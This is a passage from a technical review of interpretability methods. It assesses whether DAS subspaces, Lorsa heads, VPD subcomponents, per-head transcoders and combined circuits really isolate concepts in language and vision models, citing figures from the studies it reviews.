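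Distance from normal states was a poor way to detect swaps that depended on a planted pathway. In a randomly chosen pair of successful swaps on the pronoun task, one dependent on the pathway and one not, two common distance measures ranked the dependent swap as more unusual only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and Chen got better results in later layers by restricting each MLP neuron to the range it has when the model gives the same answer normally, then checking how much of the decision disappeared. Across the pronoun task and a second task on verb agreement, this test ranked such pairs correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, the test was right 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

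The planted pathways show that DAS will use such routes where they exist, but they don't show that ordinary models contain them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons leaving their normal range. The share was about 30% in one verb-agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred DAS in that test from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are compatible with those of Tanyel and Ayvaz because a test that restricts MLP neurons can miss effects that run through attention, and an effect can be too large even when every neuron stays within its normal range.

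### Maps that fit any hypothesis

Some newer methods replace the rotation in DAS with a non-linear map, which makes a successful swap weaker evidence about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, swaps can make almost any network appear to follow any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs produce different internal states and that, in every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.

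If every input produces a different state, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect identify the input from its state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return a state that produces that output. Researchers then attribute to the model a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen. They tested whether Pythia models represent the order of the names in the Mary-and-John task. With a non-linear map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. The map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Accuracy with linear maps followed the model's progress during training more closely, but was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

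Restricting the map to linear functions therefore helps, but changing a subspace can still cause effects that the model would not produce on its own. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), a single direction was enough to cause such an effect.

### What a claim of isolation has to show

Researchers who claim that a subspace isolates a concept should first show that swapping the subspace changes the output no more than swapping the whole state at the same place. If it changes the output more, the excess is not evidence that the model stores the concept there.

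Researchers who claim that a subspace holds a concept also have to show that changing it leaves the model's behaviour on other concepts the same. In RAVEL, swapping the subspace that DAS trained for a verb's past tense usually changed the verb's other attributes too, so the subspace would not have been specific to tense even if its effect on tense had been the right size.

Finally, the swap has to work on new inputs, including names, entities and wording not used in training. The non-linear maps in the random models failed this test, but the inflated directions that worked on new RAVEL prompts would have passed it.

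A direction may meet all these requirements even if the model doesn't use it. In the three-neuron network, changing the state along the illusory direction has the same effect as changing the whole state, works for every input, and disturbs no other concept because the network has none. The only sign that the direction is illusory is the resulting hidden state, (3, 2, 1), which no real input produces because neuron 2 is zero for all of them.

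## Do units that cut across heads and blocks separate concepts better?

If several heads compute a concept together, a subspace inside one of them can't isolate it. In the example where an even and an odd head jointly tracked two processes, stopping one process required intervening on both heads, and neither head served only that process. Researchers have therefore tried to replace heads and MLP blocks with much smaller units that can span several of them. People can often describe these units more easily than whole heads, and in one small model researchers changed a narrow behaviour by editing a single unit. There is less evidence that they isolate concepts better than a well-chosen subspace does. Most evaluations measure when a unit is active and how accurately the units reproduce the model, but not what else changes when someone removes one.

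### Thousands of small attention heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for an attention layer called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). It receives the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output. Each of its heads reads along one direction v and writes along one direction w. At position i, the head computes a single number,

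zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (v · xⱼ)

and its output is zᵢw. Only the heads with the largest z at each position contribute to the layer's output.

This restriction applies to the OV part of a head. When the researchers also gave the QK part fewer dimensions than in the original heads, the error rose sharply, so they kept the original number of QK dimensions and saved parameters by making groups of Lorsa heads share one attention pattern.

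| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Its Lorsa replacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Its Lorsa replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Separate attention patterns | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". If "thank you" occurred earlier and the current token is "thank", the head raises the logit of "you". Two of the model's original heads contribute almost equally to this Lorsa head, and both perform induction more generally. The Lorsa head is therefore much more specific than either original head, but a researcher who looked at just one original head would find only about half of it.

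To see how often a Lorsa head is spread over several original heads, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributes to it and counted how many are needed to account for 90% of the total. In Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. He and colleagues write in the main text that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, but by this count it is about half. Neither figure shows that the original model divides its computation this way, since a different replacement could produce the same output from different units.

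The units also do not always match concepts that a person would want to remove. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B bring information about the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, but none of the heads is specific to 36, so removing any of them would also affect sums with other numbers. Another head, which responds when the second number in an addition ends in 4, is also strongly active on a football team's "4-4-2 formation".

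To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each unit from examples and then use the description to predict the unit's activity on further text. They compared Lorsa heads with SAE features in two ways in each layer of Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. By this test, Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features. The test doesn't measure whether removing a unit would leave unrelated behaviour intact.

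Lorsa also reproduces the attention layer's output inexactly, missing 11.3% of the variance in one test. Its error is generally larger than that of an SAE on the same layer, but its task is harder because an SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct. The two tend to make large errors on the same tokens, so using both may not recover much of what either misses.

### Splitting the model's own weights

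Lorsa approximates a layer with a new one. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which a team based mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, splits the model's existing weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

As in SVD, each subcomponent reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. But the directions of different subcomponents need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the rank of W. So in principle, features in superposition can each have their own subcomponent. The method treats all the heads of a layer as one large matrix, so a subcomponent can include weights from several heads.

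There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Training chooses between them by pursuing four aims:

1. The subcomponents should add up to the original weights. Training penalises the squared entries of Δ.
2. As few subcomponents as possible should matter for any token. A separate network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token, and training penalises high values.
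3. Removing unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output unchanged.
4. Each subcomponent should be simple. Having rank one already limits its complexity, and training adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often.

For the third aim, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask value

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays fully on. If g is 0, it can take any strength from fully off to fully on, and if g is 0.6, it keeps at least 60% of its strength. Training penalises the KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's output.

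The fourth aim is necessary because two unrelated subcomponents can merge into one. If both write along u, then

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which still has rank one. When the two are never important at the same token, merging them doesn't increase the number of important subcomponents, so the second aim gives no reason to keep them apart. VPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens in a batch for which a subcomponent is important. A merged subcomponent that is important for 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480. Two separate ones with 250 tokens each have a total of about 3,990, so separating them is better.

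The researchers had seen signs of such merging. Some subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the input's dot product with v was large and positive, and another when it was large and negative. The toy model of superposition similarly stored pairs of features in opposite directions.

### Why every combination matters

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both has no effect, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant subcomponents together could miss them. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the third aim.

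A lookup table would also pass a test that removes all the unimportant subcomponents at once. For each text in the training data, one could invent a subcomponent that produces the correct output alone and is important only for that text, then add a final subcomponent so that they all sum to the original weights. This would reproduce the model's behaviour on those texts but reveal nothing about how the model works. If the test can leave some of the unimportant subcomponents on, their outputs interfere and the lookup table fails.

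There are far too many combinations to test them all. VPD's direct predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), was studied mainly on toy models, as was the earlier attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). SPD tested random combinations, which can miss serious errors. Suppose that, of 100 unimportant subcomponents, 50 each raise a logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. With random mask values, most of these effects cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. Keeping only the 50 that raise the logit gives an error of 5. VPD therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the mask values that cause the largest error, and trains the subcomponents to reduce that error.

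The same example shows why a decomposition can be correct without withstanding every possible attack. In superposition, inactive features cause many small errors that normally cancel. An optimiser that can choose different masks for each text could make those errors add up and break even a correct decomposition. In evaluations, the researchers make the optimiser use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that recur across the batch.

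Their study of brackets shows that the usual test of a circuit, ablating everything outside it at once, can hide parts that the model needs. After "<u, v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicts ">" correctly when everything else is off, but fails completely under adversarial masks. They also built a larger circuit that withstands such masks. With everything outside this larger circuit off, removing its subcomponents in the layer 1 attention output left the probability of ">" at almost 1, so that layer seemed unnecessary. Removing the same subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit under adversarial masks gave 0.021, close to the true effect.

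### What VPD found in a small language model

The researchers trained a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. SVD would give up to 18,432 directions for the same matrices. VPD can use more subcomponents than the matrices' total rank, but here it used fewer.

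The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's.

| What remained in the model | Cross-entropy loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
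| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents thus reduces accuracy as much as undoing most of the training, although the later stages of training reduce the loss only slowly. Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential, and VPD only partly achieves its third aim.

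In the attention layer the researchers studied most closely, no query or key subcomponent was confined to one head. They consider this weak evidence of shared computation. The method also favours subcomponents that span several heads, because one that spans six heads counts once towards the penalty on important subcomponents, whereas six separate ones would count six times.

A case study of attention to the previous token provides better evidence. The score of a head splits into contributions from pairs of subcomponents,

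score = Σ (xᵢ · v_q)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · xⱼ)

where q runs over the query subcomponents, k runs over the key subcomponents, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. For each head, the formula uses only the parts of u_q and u_k that belong to that head. One pair, important for nearly every token, raised attention to nearby tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attended there. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this is weak.

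The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, newlines and common words such as "the", to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Deleting the query subcomponent would therefore damage both this behaviour and attention to the previous token. To separate the two, a researcher would have to remove one query-key pair's contribution to the attention scores.

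A more specialised behaviour was less spread out across heads. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches key subcomponents for "it" and "there". Its interaction with the "it" subcomponent is strong in one head, weak in a second and almost absent from the other four. This interaction is also crude, since "is" often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

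The bracket study comes closest to isolating a concept. Two MLP subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3, strongly promote ">". Removing either reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to below 0.25, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then gave more probability to other closing symbols, such as ")". It apparently still represented that something had to be closed, but not which type of bracket. This result comes from one prompt, and the researchers did not report how the same removals affect other text.

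### Editing one subcomponent by hand

In another experiment, the researchers did measure side effects. They changed the model so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, turning ":" into ":o". The colon has many other uses, so a rule for the token alone would have been too broad. They found six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They chose one of these and replaced its write direction u with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o":

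W′ = W − uvᵀ + βovᵀ

β has whichever sign raises the logit of "o". Like other edits to MLP weights, this one leaves the model's behavior on unrelated text unchanged only to the extent that the activations on that text are perpendicular to v.

The edit worked, and the researchers compared its side effects with those of a LoRA, a small low-rank change to the weights, trained for the same purpose. They measured how much each changed the model's predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text from the whole dataset. A LoRA trained on only ten examples did less damage than the hand edit near the emoticons but more across the dataset. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did less damage on both measures.

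So the hand edit had one advantage when training data was very scarce. It also needed no labelled examples, and a person can see what it changes. But the researchers describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Editing a concept that shares its subcomponents with other concepts would be harder.

### Does a larger dictionary split the concept?

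SAEs and similar methods suffer from feature splitting. When researchers allow more features, training often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, a feature for cities might split into separate features for French and Japanese cities. Removing one narrow feature then leaves most of the concept in place, and what counts as a unit depends on how many features researchers allow.

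The researchers looked for splitting in VPD and in transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. The number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the number available from half to four times that of the main experiment.

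The third aim explains the difference. Suppose a mechanism were split into ten narrow subcomponents, each of which could produce the mechanism's full output in a different context. When one is important, the other nine are not, so the masks can leave them on. The output could then be up to ten times too large, so training penalises the split.

Matching features between smaller and larger versions seems to show an even greater advantage for VPD. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features in use had more than one match in a version with 32,000. Between the smallest and largest versions of VPD, the figure was 2.7%. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions, and VPD's subcomponents differ a lot between runs. Even when only the random seed changed, the average similarity between a write direction and its best match was 0.48. Many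 subcomponents probably had no match at all, so the stable number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

Per-layer transcoders trained to reproduce each block's output had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs. If another run of VPD divides the weights differently, it is hard to say that a given subcomponent is the model's own unit for a concept. The researchers suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful.

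Neither method is more accurate overall. With the same number of active units, VPD initially increased the loss less than transcoders did. However, the researchers had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce individual blocks. When they trained both on the final output, the best transcoders increased the loss by about 0.2 in their preferred setting, compared with about 0.4 for VPD.

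The transcoders' advantage depended on that setting. Some were trained on the original input to each block, and others on inputs that carried errors from earlier transcoders. When they were tested in the setting they had not been trained for, the increase in loss rose to between about 1.6 and 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for specific errors, while VPD's units remained closer to the model's own computation.

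### How much the finer units cost

Both methods need far more parameters than the parts of the model they explain. A Lorsa layer has eight times as many as the original attention layer, and most of its heads are inactive, so much of the computation is wasted. VPD's subcomponents are small, but the network that predicts their importance has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the whole language model. Training VPD also used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the language model, and each step required several passes through the model.

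Lorsa has been applied to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, but VPD's main results come from a model less than a hundredth of that size. VPD's researchers expect to need better adversarial optimisers and importance networks for larger models. The simple behaviours they studied, such as closing brackets, may also be easier to separate than the concepts a large model uses.

### The case for keeping features inside one head

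Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They argue that different attention heads handle different concepts, so an encoder that combines all heads will mix those concepts. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is sometimes misled by words it reads in a picture. For example, it may classify a photo of a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written across the photo.

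The researchers trained a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each head, so each feature can respond to only one head. A shared decoder predicts the whole layer's output. By contrast, the SAEs that researchers used to survey GPT-2's heads read all the heads in a layer together.

Liu and colleagues used the features to find heads that read text. A feature probably represents a type of object if CLIP's representations of the images that activate it are similar, and text if those images have little in common except writing. They averaged this similarity over each head's features and selected the heads with the lowest averages. They then blocked these heads from passing information from the image to the position where CLIP forms its overall representation.

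Across five CLIP models, this raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of misleading photos and from 55.1% to 69.9% on another. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only one percentage point. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.2 points, but also made the gains smaller. In these models, whole heads can therefore separate reading from recognising objects quite well.

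The researchers tested whether the separate encoders helped by comparing them with an encoder of equal capacity that reads all heads. The table gives the correlation between each ranking of heads and the measured effect of suppressing them one at a time. Text attribution, an alternative score, measures how much a head's features depend on the part of an image that contains text.

| Measure | CLIP B/16, separate encoders | CLIP B/16, all heads together | CLIP H/14, separate encoders | CLIP H/14, all heads together |
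|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance missed | 8.8–12.0% | 6.8–9.4% | 13.6–25.8% | 10.7–21.4% |
| Correlation, image similarity | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Correlation, text attribution | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy gained, text attribution | 12.5 points | 14.4 points | 15.3 points | 17.6 points |

Separate encoders were much better for ranking heads by image similarity, a method that requires no examples with added text. They had no advantage with text attribution, and they reconstructed the output less accurately.

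These results support using separate encoders to choose heads, but they provide little evidence about whether combined encoders mix concepts. In the combined version, the head that contributed most to a feature typically supplied only 10% to 14% of it, yet the researchers had to assign each feature to a single head in order to rank the heads. A feature that represents one concept spread over ten heads would do badly in this test, even if it isolated that concept perfectly.

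The argument also assumes that heads divide the work. The researchers applied their method only to the last fifth of CLIP's layers, where the heads' outputs are approximately uncorrelated. But heads with uncorrelated outputs can still work together, since two heads that attend to different tokens may produce nearly unrelated outputs even though later layers depend on their sum. In one example, one head responded to the word "cauliflower" but not to "pot", and another responded to "pot" but not to "cauliflower". Reading text is therefore spread over several heads, although each may be fairly specialised.

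The two approaches may suit different layers and behaviours. VPD's clearest evidence for units that cross heads concerns attention to the previous token in an early layer of a language model, whereas CLIP's late heads separate two broad abilities. Neither study compared both types of unit on the same concept in the same language model by measuring the damage to other concepts.

### Can the architecture keep concepts apart?

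Researchers could also try to prevent concepts from spreading over several heads. *Gated Attention Blocks* (2023) tested a step towards this in toy models trained on skip-trigrams that share their first token. In one model with four heads, four of the five rules each had their own head, and the fifth was spread over all four heads. The researchers trained a new block with eight heads to copy the original four-head block. For each pair of positions, every head had a gate between 0 and 1 that controlled how much information it could pass. Training penalised two half-open gates more than one fully open gate, which discouraged spreading a rule over several heads.

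Afterwards, each rule had its own head, and the new block still predicted the right token when the researchers removed any combination of the other heads. They got the same result in their other toy models. But they did not test an ungated block with eight heads, so the extra heads may account for some of the improvement. The penalty discourages heads from sharing a rule, but it does not discourage one head from learning several rules. Because the block learns to copy a finished model, it may produce the same output by a different method.

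Training the language model itself with sparse weights would avoid that last problem. If most weights stay at zero throughout training, each head or neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which should make its connections easier to trace. But two unrelated concepts can still share a neuron if they use the same few connections, and a model with so few connections may need many more neurons to predict text as well as a dense model.

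## Can the circuit for a complex concept be built from circuits for simpler ones?

Researchers could find the circuits for simple concepts once and combine them to predict the circuit for a compound concept, instead of dividing a model into ever finer units. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model must be able to identify the state a city is in and the capital of a state. If each ability has its own circuit, combining the two might give the circuit for the whole question without another search of the model.

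To build a circuit for a complex concept, researchers would combine simpler circuits with set operations. The union of two circuits contains every unit in either and should support a task that needs both concepts. The intersection contains the units in both and should hold what the concepts have in common. The difference contains the units in the first circuit but not the second and should hold what is specific to the first concept.

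A complex concept's circuit can be built from simpler ones only if the simpler circuits are stable, so that two searches for the same concept find the same units. They must also be specific, since we learn nothing about a particular compound concept from a circuit that serves every task. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components often lack this specificity. The simpler circuits also must not interfere with each other when they are active together.

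A set also has no order. Reversing A B C and then repeating the last letter gives C B A A, while repeating first and then reversing gives C C B A. The union of the two circuits is the same in both cases, so something else has to determine which operation comes first.

### Combining circuits for string edits

In the most direct test, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (*Circuit Compositions*, 2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten string-edit operations and combinations of them.

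| Operation | Input | Output | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D | 100% |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D | 99.9% |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D | 94.3% |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A | 98.9% |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A | 99.6% |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A | 99.2% |
| append | A B , C D | A B C D | 84.8% |
| prepend | A B , C D | C D A B | 83.2% |
| remove_first | A B , C D | C D | 97.5% |
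| remove_second | A B , C D | A B | 99.9% |

For each operation, they trained a mask over the individual coordinates of the attention and MLP outputs. The mask replaces each coordinate zᵢ with

mᵢzᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)z̄ᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(βsᵢ)

Here z̄ᵢ is the coordinate's average over inputs for that operation, and σ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts sᵢ so that the masked model's predictions match the full model's, and it penalises the sum of the mᵢ. As β grows during training, every mᵢ approaches 0 or 1, and the coordinates whose mᵢ approaches 1 form the circuit. In tests on four small transformers compiled from program code, the method recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

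The copy circuit kept about 13% of the coordinates, the repeat circuit 20%, and the prepend circuit, the largest, 39%. For most pairs of circuits, the coordinates in both made up 20% to 30% of those in at least one of them. For two random sets the size of the copy and repeat circuits, this figure would be about 9%, so the overlap is well above chance.

Mondorf and colleagues then formed unions and measured their accuracy on the separate operations. The table gives some of the largest gains and losses.

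| Union | Tested on | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat ∪ reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap ∪ repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap ∪ reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| reverse ∪ echo | shift | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| swap ∪ reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| shift ∪ echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 46% |
| reverse ∪ echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
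| swap ∪ repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

A union can therefore do something that neither circuit does alone, but not necessarily what the proposal predicts. Repeating and reversing A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D. Echo could be explained afterwards as a forward copy followed by the first letter of the reversed string, but it doesn't follow from the definitions of the two operations. The researchers also never tested a union on the natural compound task, which would be to apply its two operations in turn.

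Some of the gains may come from size alone, since a union keeps more of the model than either circuit does, and the full model can do all ten operations. Mondorf and colleagues compared unions only with the separate circuits, not with a circuit enlarged by random units. Short strings may also raise some scores, since swap and reverse give the same output for strings of up to three letters.

The losses may come from mean ablation, which has no effect on a unit whose value is the same on every text in the reference set. Training would therefore leave such a unit out of the circuit, even if it determines which operation the decoder performs. In a union, every unit outside both circuits is fixed at its average for the first operation, which could keep the model performing that operation. This would explain why the union of swap and repeat still scored 84% on swap but 0% on repeat. The first operation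 also lost less performance than the second in the unions of reverse with echo and of shift with echo.

### Merging 39 circuits

Unions don't always do this much damage. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) reports that the method in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) produced two GPT-2 circuits whose union largely preserved performance on both tasks. Wei and colleagues themselves joined 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detects one English vowel or consonant in a recorded syllable.

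Taking the simple union of two vowel circuits worked much worse than running them separately. Circuits that kept many weights overwhelmed those that kept few, and some weights that helped one circuit harmed the other. The researchers therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time, accepting a merge only if every sound's detection score stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The merged system identified 64.8% of two-sound syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for the separate circuits.

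None of the 39 circuits can identify a syllable on its own. Instead, a further circuit determines whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and a fixed procedure then runs the two detectors and puts their answers in that order. This works slightly better with the separate circuits than with the merged ones, so merging did not create the ability to identify syllables. The result shows that many circuits can share weights if researchers check every merge, but not that a union computes a compound concept.

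### Intersections and differences

*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) uses intersections and differences to look for Python concepts in an eight-layer transformer trained on code. The concepts are 43 kinds of syntax, such as a for loop, and 63 built-in names, such as "print". Wilam generated 50 short programs for each of 1,276 combinations and recorded which coordinates of each MLP block's output, called "neurons" in the paper, were consistently active. The model's design keeps most of these neurons at zero. The circuit for a for loop is the set of neurons consistently active in for-loop programs regardless of the built-in name.

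Some of these neurons may respond only to the word "for", so Wilam removed those that were also active when the word appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. The most favourable results came from layer 5 with the strictest threshold, where 10 of 16 neurons remained for six simple statements such as "break" and "import", 32 of 55 for other constructs with keywords, and none of 36 for built-in names. On average, between 1.6% and 9.9% of a syntax circuit remained, depending on the thresholds.

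All 106 concepts had a circuit before the subtraction, but this is weak evidence because a neuron active on all Python code would remain in every intersection. The subtraction is more informative, though it removes only what the chosen comparison texts activate. The paper describes the 1,276 combinations as complete, but 43 times 63 is 2,709, so some must be missing.

Wilam did not ablate any of these neurons or test composition. The circuits for "for loop" and "print" contain only neurons that are active in every combination, so their union automatically lies within the set of neurons active for "print" inside a for loop. To test composition with the existing data, one would have to count how many neurons in that set belong to neither circuit.

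*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) divides an image classifier's response to a whole picture into several circuits. Each circuit begins with a neuron whose activation is among the top 1% for the dataset. The method connects this neuron to one in the next layer if zeroing the first strongly reduces the second's activation and the images that most activate the two neurons overlap more than average, then repeats this layer by layer. A picture of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

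Kwon and colleagues tested their circuits by intervention. Ablating the neurons in the circuits lowered the average logit in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 17.2 to 6.4, while ablating the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.7. This shows that the circuits matter for classification, but not that they are separate. Showing separation would require ablating the clock circuit and checking that the model still responded to flags as before. They also merged the circuits for a picture into one diagram, but they did not test whether one could predict the circuit for a new combination from circuits found in different pictures.

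### When two tasks share heads

Composition is more plausible if models reuse parts of circuits on their own. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such reuse in GPT-2 Medium. They compared the circuit for the Mary-and-John task with the circuit for a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits contained 32 attention heads in all and shared 25 of them, or 78%. Other pairs of tasks can share much less. Of the 18 components in the model's greater-than circuit, only three were also in the Mary-and-John circuit and four in the colour circuit.

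In both tasks, some of the shared heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ between these two steps. On the Mary-and-John task, three inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. On the colour task, three other heads direct the copying heads to the object the question is about.

The inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, but they attend to all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer. A method that counted active heads would list them as shared, although they help with only one task.

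A head with several behaviours causes a similar problem. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would appear in circuits for both years and newlines, although it seems to process them separately. In the string-edit model, the circuits for reverse, swap and shift shared 36% to 42% of their units, more than most circuits did, yet the reverse circuit scored 1% on swap and 0% on shift.

Besides measuring overlap between the circuits, Merullo and colleagues intervened on the model. Without intervention, GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they forced the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and to 93.7% when they also did this with a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. They had to know the right answer to choose which colours to target, so the higher accuracy alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from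 the copying heads, which attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit. This suggests that the inhibition and copying heads form a reusable part, at least for tasks in which the model chooses between words in the prompt.

### Many circuits for one task

Researchers who combine circuits must also choose which ones to use, because a task can have several. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, repeatedly searched GPT-2 for Mary-and-John circuits, penalising connections that an earlier search had selected. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Each circuit always preferred the right name, even with every other connection set to zero. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of 20 searches, only 11 appeared in all 20.

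Chen and colleagues attribute this to superposition and the enormous number of possible circuits. If connections contribute roughly additively to the output, many different sets of connections will have nearly the same total effect. For example, if three connections add 1, 2 and 3 to the logit of the right answer, keeping only the third has the same effect as keeping only the first two.

Still, the circuits share 11 connections, which every search found. These alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them reached 86.7%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers excluded these three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It did find good circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, so this seemingly simple task may combine simpler ones.

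Circuits also vary with the words in the prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model was given a sequence of words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and had to produce the next word. They took the words from four bands of word frequency or from a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits for the same band and 0.366 between two circuits for different bands.

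These structural differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections found for only one band helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could detect functional differences, since it identified circuits that differed in function when Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules.

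This instability is a serious problem for set differences. If two circuits of equal size for the same task have an overlap of 0.385, each shares about 56% of its connections with the other. Subtracting one from the other should leave nothing, but it leaves about 44% of a circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which would make the sets more reliable before anyone combines them.

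### Why two effects need not add up

Even stable circuits can interfere, because neurons and attention heads respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Suppose two circuits share the neuron

n = ReLU(1 + p + q)

The circuit for concept A sets p to 2 when A is present, and the circuit for concept B sets q to −3 when B is present. Each variable is 0 when its concept is absent. For later layers, a value above 1 indicates A and a value below 1 indicates B.

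| Text contains | 1 + p + q | n | Change in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A | 3 | 3 | +2 |
| Only B | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

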